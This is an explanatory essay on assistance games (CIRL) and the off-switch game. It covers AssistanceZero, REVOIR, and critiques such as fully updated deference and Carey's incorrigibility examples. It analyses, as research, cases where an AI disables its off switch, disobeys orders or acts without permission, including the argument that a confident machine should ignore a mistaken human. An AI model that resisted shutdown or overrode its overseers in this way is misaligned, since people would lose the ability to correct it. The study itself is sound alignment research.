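Russell's 1998 method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers an agent's purpose from its behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in using it to align a robot. The first is that a robot watching someone make coffee might learn the goal of getting coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by rewarding the robot when the person gets coffee. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently and in silence teaches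 the robot less than someone who explains the steps, shows it where the spare beans are and warns it about leaving the pot on the hotplate.

They therefore treated the problem as a game with two players who share a payoff. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and Russell later renamed it the *assistance game*. Formally, it is the tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

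| Part | Meaning | Example: helping someone cook |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What is in the pan and the cupboard |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the person and to the robot | Chopping, stirring, asking |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The chance that the sauce burns if nobody stirs |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, the person's preference parameter | How much the cook cares about salt, speed and mess |
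| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The payoff, which is the same for both players | How good this step is for the cook |
| P₀(s, θ) | The prior, or the probability of each starting state and each θ | Most cooks dislike burnt garlic |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much later steps count |

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action and observe the other's action. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), the discounted sum of the shared payoffs.

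Economists study a similar situation when an employer sets incentives for an employee. The employee has their own desires, but the robot in this game has none, so any misalignment comes entirely from what the robot does not know about θ. This is true by definition in the game rather than a finding about machines, and the distinction becomes important when the robot is a trained neural network.

### Why the best strategies include teaching and asking

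Two-player problems with private information are usually very hard to compute, because each player has to reason about what the other has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this game is easier because θ is the only private information. The game can be treated as a problem for a single coach who instructs both players without knowing θ. At each step, the coach gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". The coach then watches what the person does and updates the probability of each θ by Bayes' rule, multiplying its old probability by the chance that a person with that θ would have acted that way.

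The coach is a single decision-maker who cannot see everything, so the coach's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The paper's first theorem is that every assistance game has an equivalent POMDP with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. It follows that an optimal pair of strategies need only depend on the present state and the robot's current belief about θ.

The reduction also explains how teaching and asking questions can arise without anyone programming them. Whatever the robot learns now will improve its later actions, and the person shares in the benefit. The person can therefore do better overall by choosing a slightly worse action today if the robot learns more from it. Similarly, the robot does better by asking a question when the answer might change what it does and the likely improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

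Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to test the value of teaching. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid in which some squares were worth more than others, and the robot inferred the values from the route. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. In one condition, the person gave an "expert" demonstration, which collected as much value as possible along the way. In the other, the person gave up some of that value to visit more informative squares. The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, using worlds with 3 features and worlds with 10.

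The robot did better after the instructive demonstrations than after the expert's on all three measures, including how much value it lost through not knowing the true preferences (F > 962, p < 0.0001). The expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that square was. In a follow-up, the robot lost the least value when it expected the person to act well but imperfectly. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, too many different preferences predicted the same route.

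The experiment involved no real people, and its simulated teacher was designed around the robot's learning method. The results therefore show that such teaching would help, but not that people teach this way.

### Paperclips and staples

Russell's group invented the smallest useful assistance game for the 2016 paper, and he explains it at length in the book. Harriet wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *t* dollars to her and a staple is worth 1 − *t*. Harriet knows *t*, but the robot knows only that *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Harriet goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

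Suppose first that Harriet ignores the robot. Two paperclips are worth 2*t*, two staples are worth 2(1 − *t*), and one of each is always worth $1. She therefore makes two paperclips if *t* is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below, and she has no reason to make one of each unless *t* is exactly 0.5.

If a robot that expects this behaviour sees two paperclips, it concludes that *t* lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. It then makes 90 paperclips, which have an expected value of 90 × $0.75 = $67.50, compared with $50 for 50 of each item. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 staples if it sees two staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that *t* is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because 90 of either item would be worth only $45.

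Harriet can predict all this, so she should count what the robot will make as well as what she makes herself:

| Harriet makes | The robot makes | Total value to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 2*t* + 90*t* = 92*t* |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − *t*) |

Making two paperclips is better for Harriet than making one of each only if 92*t* is more than 51, so *t* must be above 51/92, or about 0.554. Making two staples is better than making one of each only if 92(1 − *t*) is more than 51, so *t* must be below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between those values she should make one of each. The robot has no reason to change its response to this new strategy. If she makes one of each, it now infers that *t* is between 0.446 and 0.554, which still averages 0.5. If she makes two paperclips, the average rises to about 0.78, which makes 90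 paperclips even more attractive. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so they have reached an equilibrium.

In the case Russell used in the slides, *t* = 0.49. By herself, Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.02. With the robot watching, two staples would bring her $46.92 in all, while one of each would bring her $51. By making one of each, she gives up two cents of her own output to show the robot that she is nearly indifferent, and ends up $4.08 ahead.

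Russell writes that the robot then acts just as it would if it knew Harriet's preferences exactly, which is very nearly right. A fully informed robot would switch to 90 paperclips when 90*t* exceeded 50, at *t* = 0.556, slightly above the point at which Harriet's signal changes. Between those two values, the robot makes the wrong choice, which costs at most 11 cents.

If the robot ignores Harriet, the two produce $51.50 of value on average in this game. The average rises to $69.00 if the robot learns by watching her behave as though she were alone, and to $69.27 if she deliberately teaches it. Almost all the benefit here comes from the robot learning from her ordinary behaviour, though teaching would matter more in a game where that behaviour revealed less.

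The book is wrong that this is the only equilibrium. Another is a reversed code, in which both players treat two paperclips as a request for staples and two staples as a request for paperclips. Harriet would lose a little on her own two items, but neither player could do better by abandoning the code alone, because the robot's 90 items matter far more than her two. A robot that expected the ordinary code from someone using the reversed one would make 90 of the wrong item.

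In working out optimal strategies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the two players could agree on a plan in advance, but they conceded that nobody can program a person to follow one. A real robot has to begin with a good model of how people behave.

### Why large games are hard to compute

The paperclip game has one number to learn and ends after two moves. Bigger games are harder to solve because the coach must tell the person what to do for every possible value of θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, the coach must choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at each step. With twenty values, there are about 3.5 billion.

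In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor without losing the optimal solution, by using the fact that the person, unlike the robot, has full information. Their method also no longer required the person to be perfectly rational. In the larger games it could solve, the person again taught and the robot learned from this. Even so, planning under uncertainty still took a great deal of computation, and researchers working on assistance games kept to small grids and about ten possible preferences, often about lemons or gemstones.

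### A Minecraft assistant

Russell's own group took the largest step beyond such toy problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a person construct a house in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. The person sees the plan as a transparent overlay on the game, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does.

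The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing one of ten block types (including air). Players can move, place blocks and break them, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions. Every correct placement or removal earns both players one point, and every mistake loses them one. The preference parameter θ is the entire plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The researchers used an existing collection of houses that people had built, and kept some back for testing.

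Laidlaw and colleagues began with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The basic version contributed nothing to the house, and the best version, after much adjustment, built 7 per cent of it. They think PPO did badly because it had to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time, from a very noisy score. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any.

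One of their adjustments rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself. This is a small example of Russell's complaint about the standard model, which the researchers were trying to replace.

Their solution was to separate prediction from action. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. That search needs to know the result of each move and who is winning, but the assistant knows neither, since the result depends on what the person does next and the score depends on the hidden plan. The researchers therefore gave the network four outputs:

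- how promising each of the assistant's actions is;
- how many points the players can expect from here;
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- the person's next action.

The search uses the last two to project how the building might continue. After each round of practice, the researchers trained the network to predict the actions the search had preferred, the scores that followed, the true plan and what the simulated person had done. In a test on houses it had never seen, the assistant built 27 per cent of the structure and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers used the trained network without the search.

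The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders, some of them trained on 18 sessions with five human players. After five minutes alone, real people had finished 42 per cent of a house. Simulated builders that only maximised their score had finished about 96 per cent, which was too fast to be realistic. The best builder that only imitated people had finished 17 per cent, because its small errors accumulated. One that combined imitation with planning had finished 44 per cent, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant.

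They then compared the result with two assistants that they had built in the way companies build language models. One had learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as a coding tool completes a programmer's line. The other had received further training to imitate an expert human helper, a step called supervised fine-tuning. All of them worked with the same simulated builder:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
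|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people took part in the final study. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then four times in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They did not know which helper they had. On average, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to correction. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest itself.

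This is good evidence that researchers can solve far larger assistance games than before and that the behaviour the theory predicts appears, but weaker evidence that the method beats current practice. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the obvious rival, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn high ratings. They left it out because it is hard to judge whether a single action in Minecraft, such as a step to the left, is helpful.

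The experiment also made preferences unusually easy to learn. Each participant could see a complete plan that never changed. The researchers knew the plan too, so during training they could tell the network which house was the right answer. Nobody can supply the right answer for what a person wants from life, or even for what they want from a smaller project such as a kitchen renovation.

### From houses to conversations

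Laidlaw and colleagues proposed applying the same method to language models. The two players would take turns sending messages, and θ would be a written description of a task, shown to the user but not the assistant. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect such training to encourage clarifying questions, which RLHF discourages by scoring one answer at a time. It should also discourage deception, since fooling the user would not fool a judge that had read the description. But an assistant trained to satisfy a faulty judge would be back under the standard model, pursuing an objective that included the judge's errors.

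By September 2026, a group in Singapore and Oxford had an assistance game working with language models, without any such training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that decides whether to ask a question or proceed with the task. It uses a language model to list what the user might mean and to score how well each possibility fits the conversation. It then predicts the user's likely answers to a question, estimates how much they would improve its actions, and asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble of asking.

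Suppose an assistant is 70 per cent sure which of two restaurants its user means. A correct booking is worth 10 points to the user, a wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question takes away 1. Booking at once has an expected value of 7, while asking first gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95 per cent sure, booking at once would be worth 9.5, so it should book without asking.

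On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often went ahead without asking. Ordinary reasoning models did not adjust in this way, and asked for fewer clarifications the more they reasoned. This last result helps Russell's case, because it suggests that more reasoning does not by itself make a machine more likely to check what people want.

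REVOIR's users were themselves language models. Exact planning is intractable, so the system looks only a step or so ahead and approximates the solution that the theory describes. Other recent work raises difficulties that a better planner would not remove. *MindZero* (2026) deals with assistants that must guess a person's goal while the person is still working. An assistant that guesses too late is no help, and one that guesses too early may do a lot of work towards the wrong goal.

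*DiscoverLLM* (2026) questions the assumption that the person already knows θ. Someone who asks for help with a poem may find out what they want only by seeing a few drafts. The paper presents a way of training models to help people do this, which also worked with real users. Russell had mentioned in a note to his book that a natural next version of the game would be one in which the person doesn't know θ.

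A different response is to avoid inferring preferences altogether. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase people's ability to bring about the changes they want. Such an assistant should do the routine work and hand control back when an important decision comes up. This approach shares Russell's aim of serving preferences that nobody has written down. Anca Dragan co-authored both this paper and the original paper on assistance games.

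### How much of the problem does the framework solve?

Some alignment researchers think all this work fails to address the main difficulty. In an online exchange, Richard Ngo, who designed a course on AGI safety, wrote that assistance games account for less than 5 per cent of the conceptual work needed to solve alignment, and probably less than 1 per cent. He also thought Russell was much more confident in *Human Compatible* than such a contribution would justify.

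Rohin Shah, who had written a detailed summary of the book for his Alignment Newsletter, defended Russell by comparing the framework to the rocket equation, which gives the amount of fuel a rocket needs to reach a given speed. Shah argued that someone who wanted to go to the Moon should be excited to discover the equation, even with 99 per cent of the work still to do. Ngo replied that the rocket equation accounts for significantly more than 5 per cent of the conceptual work of getting to the Moon.

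Shah believed that much of the disagreement came from different expectations about how AGI would arrive. Russell expected something other than large neural networks. Shah thought that anyone who shared that view and had to choose an existing line of research should choose assistance games, though he would rather see whether insights from work on neural networks could carry over. Ngo denied that his objections depended on neural networks, and pointed to a published critique that did not mention them. Shah accepted this. He estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that a serious effort would fail for the reasons the critique gave, but said that if there were no other objections, researchers should obviously still try.

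The percentages are impressions that nobody could measure. Another participant gave a more useful version of the complaint, arguing that an assistance game takes for granted a rule by which the robot revises its beliefs about θ, when finding the right rule is 99 per cent of the problem. Shah agreed that this was a known problem. He said that few people worked on it because few people worked on assistance games at all, and that it was especially hard to study at a university.

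Russell's book partly supports this critic's point. If Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents and the robot has ruled out anything below 25 cents, Russell explains, more evidence will only make the robot surer that the answer is 25 cents. His solution is never to rule out a possible preference in advance. That includes preferences about things the designers have not thought of, so the robot would have to notice when what it already knew could not explain a person's choices, and work out what was missing. Russell wrote that he knew of no working example of such a robot.

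The book contains evidence for both views of its tone. Russell tells readers who fear the problem has no solution that it does have one. He also writes that researchers are "a long way" from proving the kind of theorem he wants for really intelligent machines. Shah's defence is fair to the book as a whole, but a reader who stopped after the three principles would get Ngo's impression.

AssistanceZero settles part of the dispute by showing that assistance games are compatible with neural networks, since its assistant is one. It does much less to answer the critic's question about how a machine would infer preferences, because the network learned to infer plans from behaviour by training on houses for which the researchers had the answers. This leaves open how far a machine can infer preferences without such answers, from people who make mistakes and disagree with one another.

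Large neural networks raise another difficulty. The mathematics of the game assumes that the robot has no aims except the person's. Developers cannot assume this of a network they have trained because, as Turner objected, it may not pursue what they rewarded. A language model that had learned to ask polite questions in an assistance game might have learned to care about the answers, or merely to ask in situations where asking had been rewarded during training.

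REVOIR avoids part of this problem by keeping the uncertainty outside the network. It sets out the possible intentions, their weights and the decision to ask where a programmer can inspect them, and the language model only fills in the entries. This is close to what Russell had in mind, but it is only as trustworthy as those entries. If the model omits the user's real intention, or scores it low because of objectives of its own, the calculation will give the wrong answer even though it is carried out correctly.

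## When a machine will let itself be switched off

A machine is out of control if nobody can stop it, even if it asks people questions. In *Human Compatible*, Russell called the off-switch problem "the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems". He reasoned that if people can switch a machine off, they may be able to control it in other ways too.

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell and three colleagues used a small assistance game to study whether a capable machine would allow this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that under certain conditions such a machine would, because it would expect to do better by leaving the decision to a person.

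### The game and the proof

A robot is considering a single action, which would bring a person utility *U*. The robot doesn't know *U*, but it has a probability for each value that *U* might take. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

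Both players receive the same payoff. Suppose the person knows *U* and always chooses correctly. She allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so waiting brings whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Mathematicians write this as max(*U*, 0), and the proof needs only three steps:

1. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0.
2. The same must be true on average, so E[max(*U*, 0)] is at least E[*U*] and at least 0.
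3. E[*U*] is the value of acting and 0 is the value of stopping, so waiting is never worse than either.

If the robot thinks that *U* could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than either acting or stopping. Waiting improves on acting by the harm that the person would prevent, and on stopping by the benefit that she would allow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the smaller of these two gains Δ and use it to measure the robot's incentive to defer.

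The robot gains by waiting because it can learn something about *U* from the person's decision. Uncertainty alone would not be enough, since a robot that could learn nothing more about *U* might as well act on its average value. If the threat to the robot came from lightning, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options, because lightning strikes whether or not the action is good. The coffee-fetching robot has no such reason to wait, since it takes its objective as given and treats a hand on the switch much as it would treat lightning.

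Nate Soares and three co-authors had tried a different approach in 2015. They looked for a way to adjust a given utility function so that a machine would be *corrigible*, meaning it would let people correct it or shut it down. The best they found was a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The machine that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described had a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

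### Booking a hotel

Russell's book illustrates the game with a robot deciding whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel. The robot thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely.

If the machine books at once, the expected value is 10, the midpoint of the range. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks and waits, the booking has a 60 per cent chance of being good for Harriet, in which case she approves it and its average value is 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once because Harriet would stop the bad bookings, which have a 40 per cent chance of arising and an average value of −20.

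The robot has a reason to ask even when it is fairly confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a range from −10 to +90, which makes the robot 90 per cent sure that Harriet would like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The robot still defers, but gains only half a point by doing so. If interrupting Harriet in a meeting took away one point, the robot would do better to book at once.

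### What the proof assumes

The theorem is correct, so any argument about it has to concern its assumptions, and it has quite a few:

- The person chooses correctly. She knows whether the action is good for her, and she never presses the switch, or fails to press it, by mistake.
- The robot wants only what the person wants.
- The robot's initial beliefs are sound and do not rule out the truth.
- Waiting costs nothing.
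- The game has one person, one proposed action and one round.
- The person's decision is the robot's only source of further information about *U*.
- The robot maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The result depends most on the assumption about the robot's objective, which is true by definition in this game, as in every assistance game. If a real machine had even a modest objective of its own, switching it off could set back that objective in a way that the benefit to the person did not offset.

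*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had shown that the main results also require that the machine loses nothing by waiting for a person to decide. This is a problem for a machine that makes thousands of decisions an hour, because it can't consult someone about each of them.

Neth focuses on the last assumption, about how the robot reasons. The proof resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information can never be expected to make a decision worse. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker is certain it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would have to approximate it, and an advanced machine would know that its updating might go wrong. Neth points out that even slight doubt about its updating creates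 some situation in which the machine should refuse free information.

Designers might also prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case. Such a machine sometimes avoids information because the information could mislead it. One of Neth's referees suggested that people shouldn't build machines like that. Neth replied that many people are cautious in this way and may want their machines to be too.

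These objections show that deference is not guaranteed, which is all Neth claims. How often deference would fail depends on how much the machine gains by deferring. A slight doubt about its own updating would hardly outweigh the gain of 8 points in the hotel example, but it might well outweigh a gain of half a point.

### People who make mistakes

The assumption that the person chooses correctly is the least realistic. As an illustration, suppose that Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. The robot now collects the 18 points from good bookings only when she answers correctly, which gives 18(1 − *e*). It also makes some of the bad bookings, which costs 8*e*. Waiting is therefore worth 18 − 26*e*:

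| Harriet's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of booking at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 10 | Wait |
| 10% | 15.4 | 10 | Wait |
| 30% | 10.2 | 10 | Wait |
| 40% | 7.6 | 10 | Book |

The two options are equal when *e* = 8/26, or about 31 per cent. Above that, a robot designed only to do what is best for Harriet does better to ignore her.

The confident robot tolerates much less error. With a range from −10 to +90, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so booking becomes the better choice once the error rate is just over 1.2 per cent. The error can also arise in communication, as in Neth's example of a noisy line on which the robot occasionally mistakes Harriet's "yes" for "no".

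People are usually less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a *noisily rational* person, who lets the action proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 10, Harriet approves a hotel worth 60 to her 99.8 per cent of the time, but approves one worth 5 only 62 per cent of the time. Over the original range from −40 to +60, she would be wrong in about 14 per cent of cases, and waiting would still be worth about 16.5. If she were wrong 14 per cent of the time regardless of the stakes, waiting would be worth about 14.4.

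For a robot whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives a formula for the incentive to defer:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(*C*)

π(*U*) is the chance that the person allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is how quickly that chance rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to what is good for her. It shrinks when the robot estimates that the action is very good or very bad and she is likely to overrule it.

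The same result explains when a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what to do and the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reformulates the game to include an explicit probability that the person acts rationally, much as in the hotel illustration.

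Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot extremely unsure of itself to avoid this problem also makes it less useful, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, and a very capable machine would have a great many.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, again including Russell, studies what happens when a person gives orders repeatedly and the robot learns from them. It proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she sometimes errs, a robot that works out what she wants will do better for her than one that follows her literal orders, but it has to disobey some of them. In the paper's simulations, the robot's obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right.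 The more irrational the person, the more she eventually gained from a disobedient robot, although the robot also took longer to learn from her.

This makes a robot more helpful, but it also means that its off switch may not always work. They advised aiming in the long term for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and making robots err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

### Fully updated deference

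Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot can learn only from the person's decision. They warned at the end of their paper that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), regards this as a fatal weakness in Russell's approach to shutdown. The objection is called *fully updated deference* because it concerns what happens to a machine's deference after it has updated its beliefs on all the evidence. Scott Alexander (2022) explained the objection on his blog, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, and published comments from both Russell and Yudkowsky.

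In the hotel example, suppose the robot has studied Harriet's past trips and messages and concluded that the booking is worth between 5 and 25 to her. Booking at once is worth 15 on average. A perfect Harriet would approve every time, so waiting is also worth 15 and the robot gains nothing from it. If she errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth only 15(1 − *e*), so any chance of error makes booking at once better. If Harriet then reaches for the switch, the robot will conclude that she is making a mistake, because it has ruled out every other explanation.

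If the robot is right, no harm follows, because Harriet gets a hotel she likes. But if its model of her leaves something out and the booking is really worth −30 to her, the robot will reason in the same way and ignore her just as confidently.

A machine can also resist being switched off before it has learned what people want, because it expects to find out. Alexander imagines an AI with three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI can now rule out blue paperclips, but can't tell which of the other two theories is right. If it lets itself be shut down, people will pursue the right goal, though less efficiently than it could. MIRI argues that the AI would do better to keep people away from the switch, find out which theory is true, and then pursue that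 goal itself.

Russell replied that the example assumes the disaster from the start, because an AI could be certain that people want one of three kinds of office supplies only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. As in the book, he argued that the prior must never exclude the truth. An AI with a suitably broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing as long as it had something important to learn. If it eventually learned people's preferences correctly, it would not need to defer, because it would already be doing what they wanted.

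He also denied that the AI could simply carry on observing. He argued that continuing to run is an action like any other and might do harm, for example if the machine were blocking a railway line. Unless the AI was certain that people would allow it to keep running, the theorem would apply and it should let them decide. If continued observation was guaranteed to be harmless, Russell saw no problem.

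Defenders of assistance games add that a machine with a long future loses little by waiting. If it expected to operate for a billion years, a delay of a thousand years would take up about a millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it offered more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He believes any learning rule people can currently state would, by then, have settled on something far from real human values. A perfect rule, if somebody found one, would produce a machine that people could safely leave in charge. It would still not let anyone switch it off, and if the programmers had left out a line of code, it would not let them add it.

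Alexander thought the dispute came down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. That seems right, and Russell's insistence on a broad prior answers the problem only if designers can follow it. Russell considered a small failure, in which the prior excludes people's true utility function but allows one that is 0.1 per cent different. He argued that people would then get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility available, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. But he measures the error by its consequences, and so assumes that they are small. The theorem on incomplete objectives from Russell's centre gives a reason to doubt this, because a machine that optimises a nearly complete list of human concerns can still drive the missing one to its lowest possible value.

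Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because a robot that knew Harriet's preferences perfectly could still be ignorant of a fact about the world, such as a flood at the hotel that morning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this point in a footnote. It gives even such a robot some reason to leave its off switch working. The strength of that reason depends on how often people know something relevant that the machine doesn't, which would presumably happen less as machines improved.

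A machine can also stop learning before it identifies a person's goal. A lemma in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a robot watching a person who acts as if she were alone. If her action would be best under two different goals, the robot cannot become certain which goal is hers by seeing it. For example, someone who puts the kettle on may want tea or coffee. The robot remains uncertain, but it needs a more informative action or an answer from her before its uncertainty can help her.

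### Faults that the machine cannot see

People want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the theorem gives least protection in that case, because a mistake in the machine's reward function or prior can remove its incentive to obey.

In Carey's example, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead. A machine with this fault rates the risky action higher whatever θ is, so neither orders nor evidence about θ will change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases the machine has the fault and θ is 1, and the result is a loss of 50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, and since the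 most anyone can gain is 2, the person loses on average whatever she does.

Adding an off switch does not help if the machine can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty machine calculates that carrying on is worth more than stopping. If the machine has to obey a shutdown order, the person can do much better by ordering the safe action, then ordering a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

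The problem returns if the machine can avoid the switch. Carey considered giving it a large reward for shutting down, but then even a machine that works properly would shut itself down and do no work. Another idea is to give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if it slightly increases it, perhaps because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else.

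Carey therefore recommended a small, simple shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. Ideally, people would be able to verify its code. The machine would also need to have no incentive to remove the module. A legal duty to fit an off switch, which Russell supports, would be far more useful if engineers knew how to build one like this. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so he was calling for an additional safeguard more than rejecting the framework.

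Milli and colleagues had examined a less dramatic fault, in which the robot's model leaves out some features the person cares about. The omission made their simulated robot less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes worse for the person than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient. These results support Russell's advice to keep the prior broad.

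They proposed a check for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, and tests whether its model can explain them. If not, it continues to obey. This improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others. Carey replied that the check relies on the robot perceiving the orders correctly. A robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, and gives both the same label, will predict the person's orders perfectly and pass the test. It will then do the bad action every time, even when the good action is shutting down.

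### When the machine knows things that people do not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber and colleagues, who included Russell, dropped this assumption but kept the person perfectly rational and gave both players the same payoffs. They found that the best strategy for the pair can require the machine to act without deferring to the person.

Their example is an assistant that helps someone delete files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only she knows. The assistant has obtained some code, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0, and otherwise it depends on the combination:

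| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A person with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1, so she refuses. With version 2.0 the average is +2, so she agrees. The overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any question concerns modern code, so she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other strategy does as well, so an assistant devoted entirely to her interests will sometimes act without her permission.

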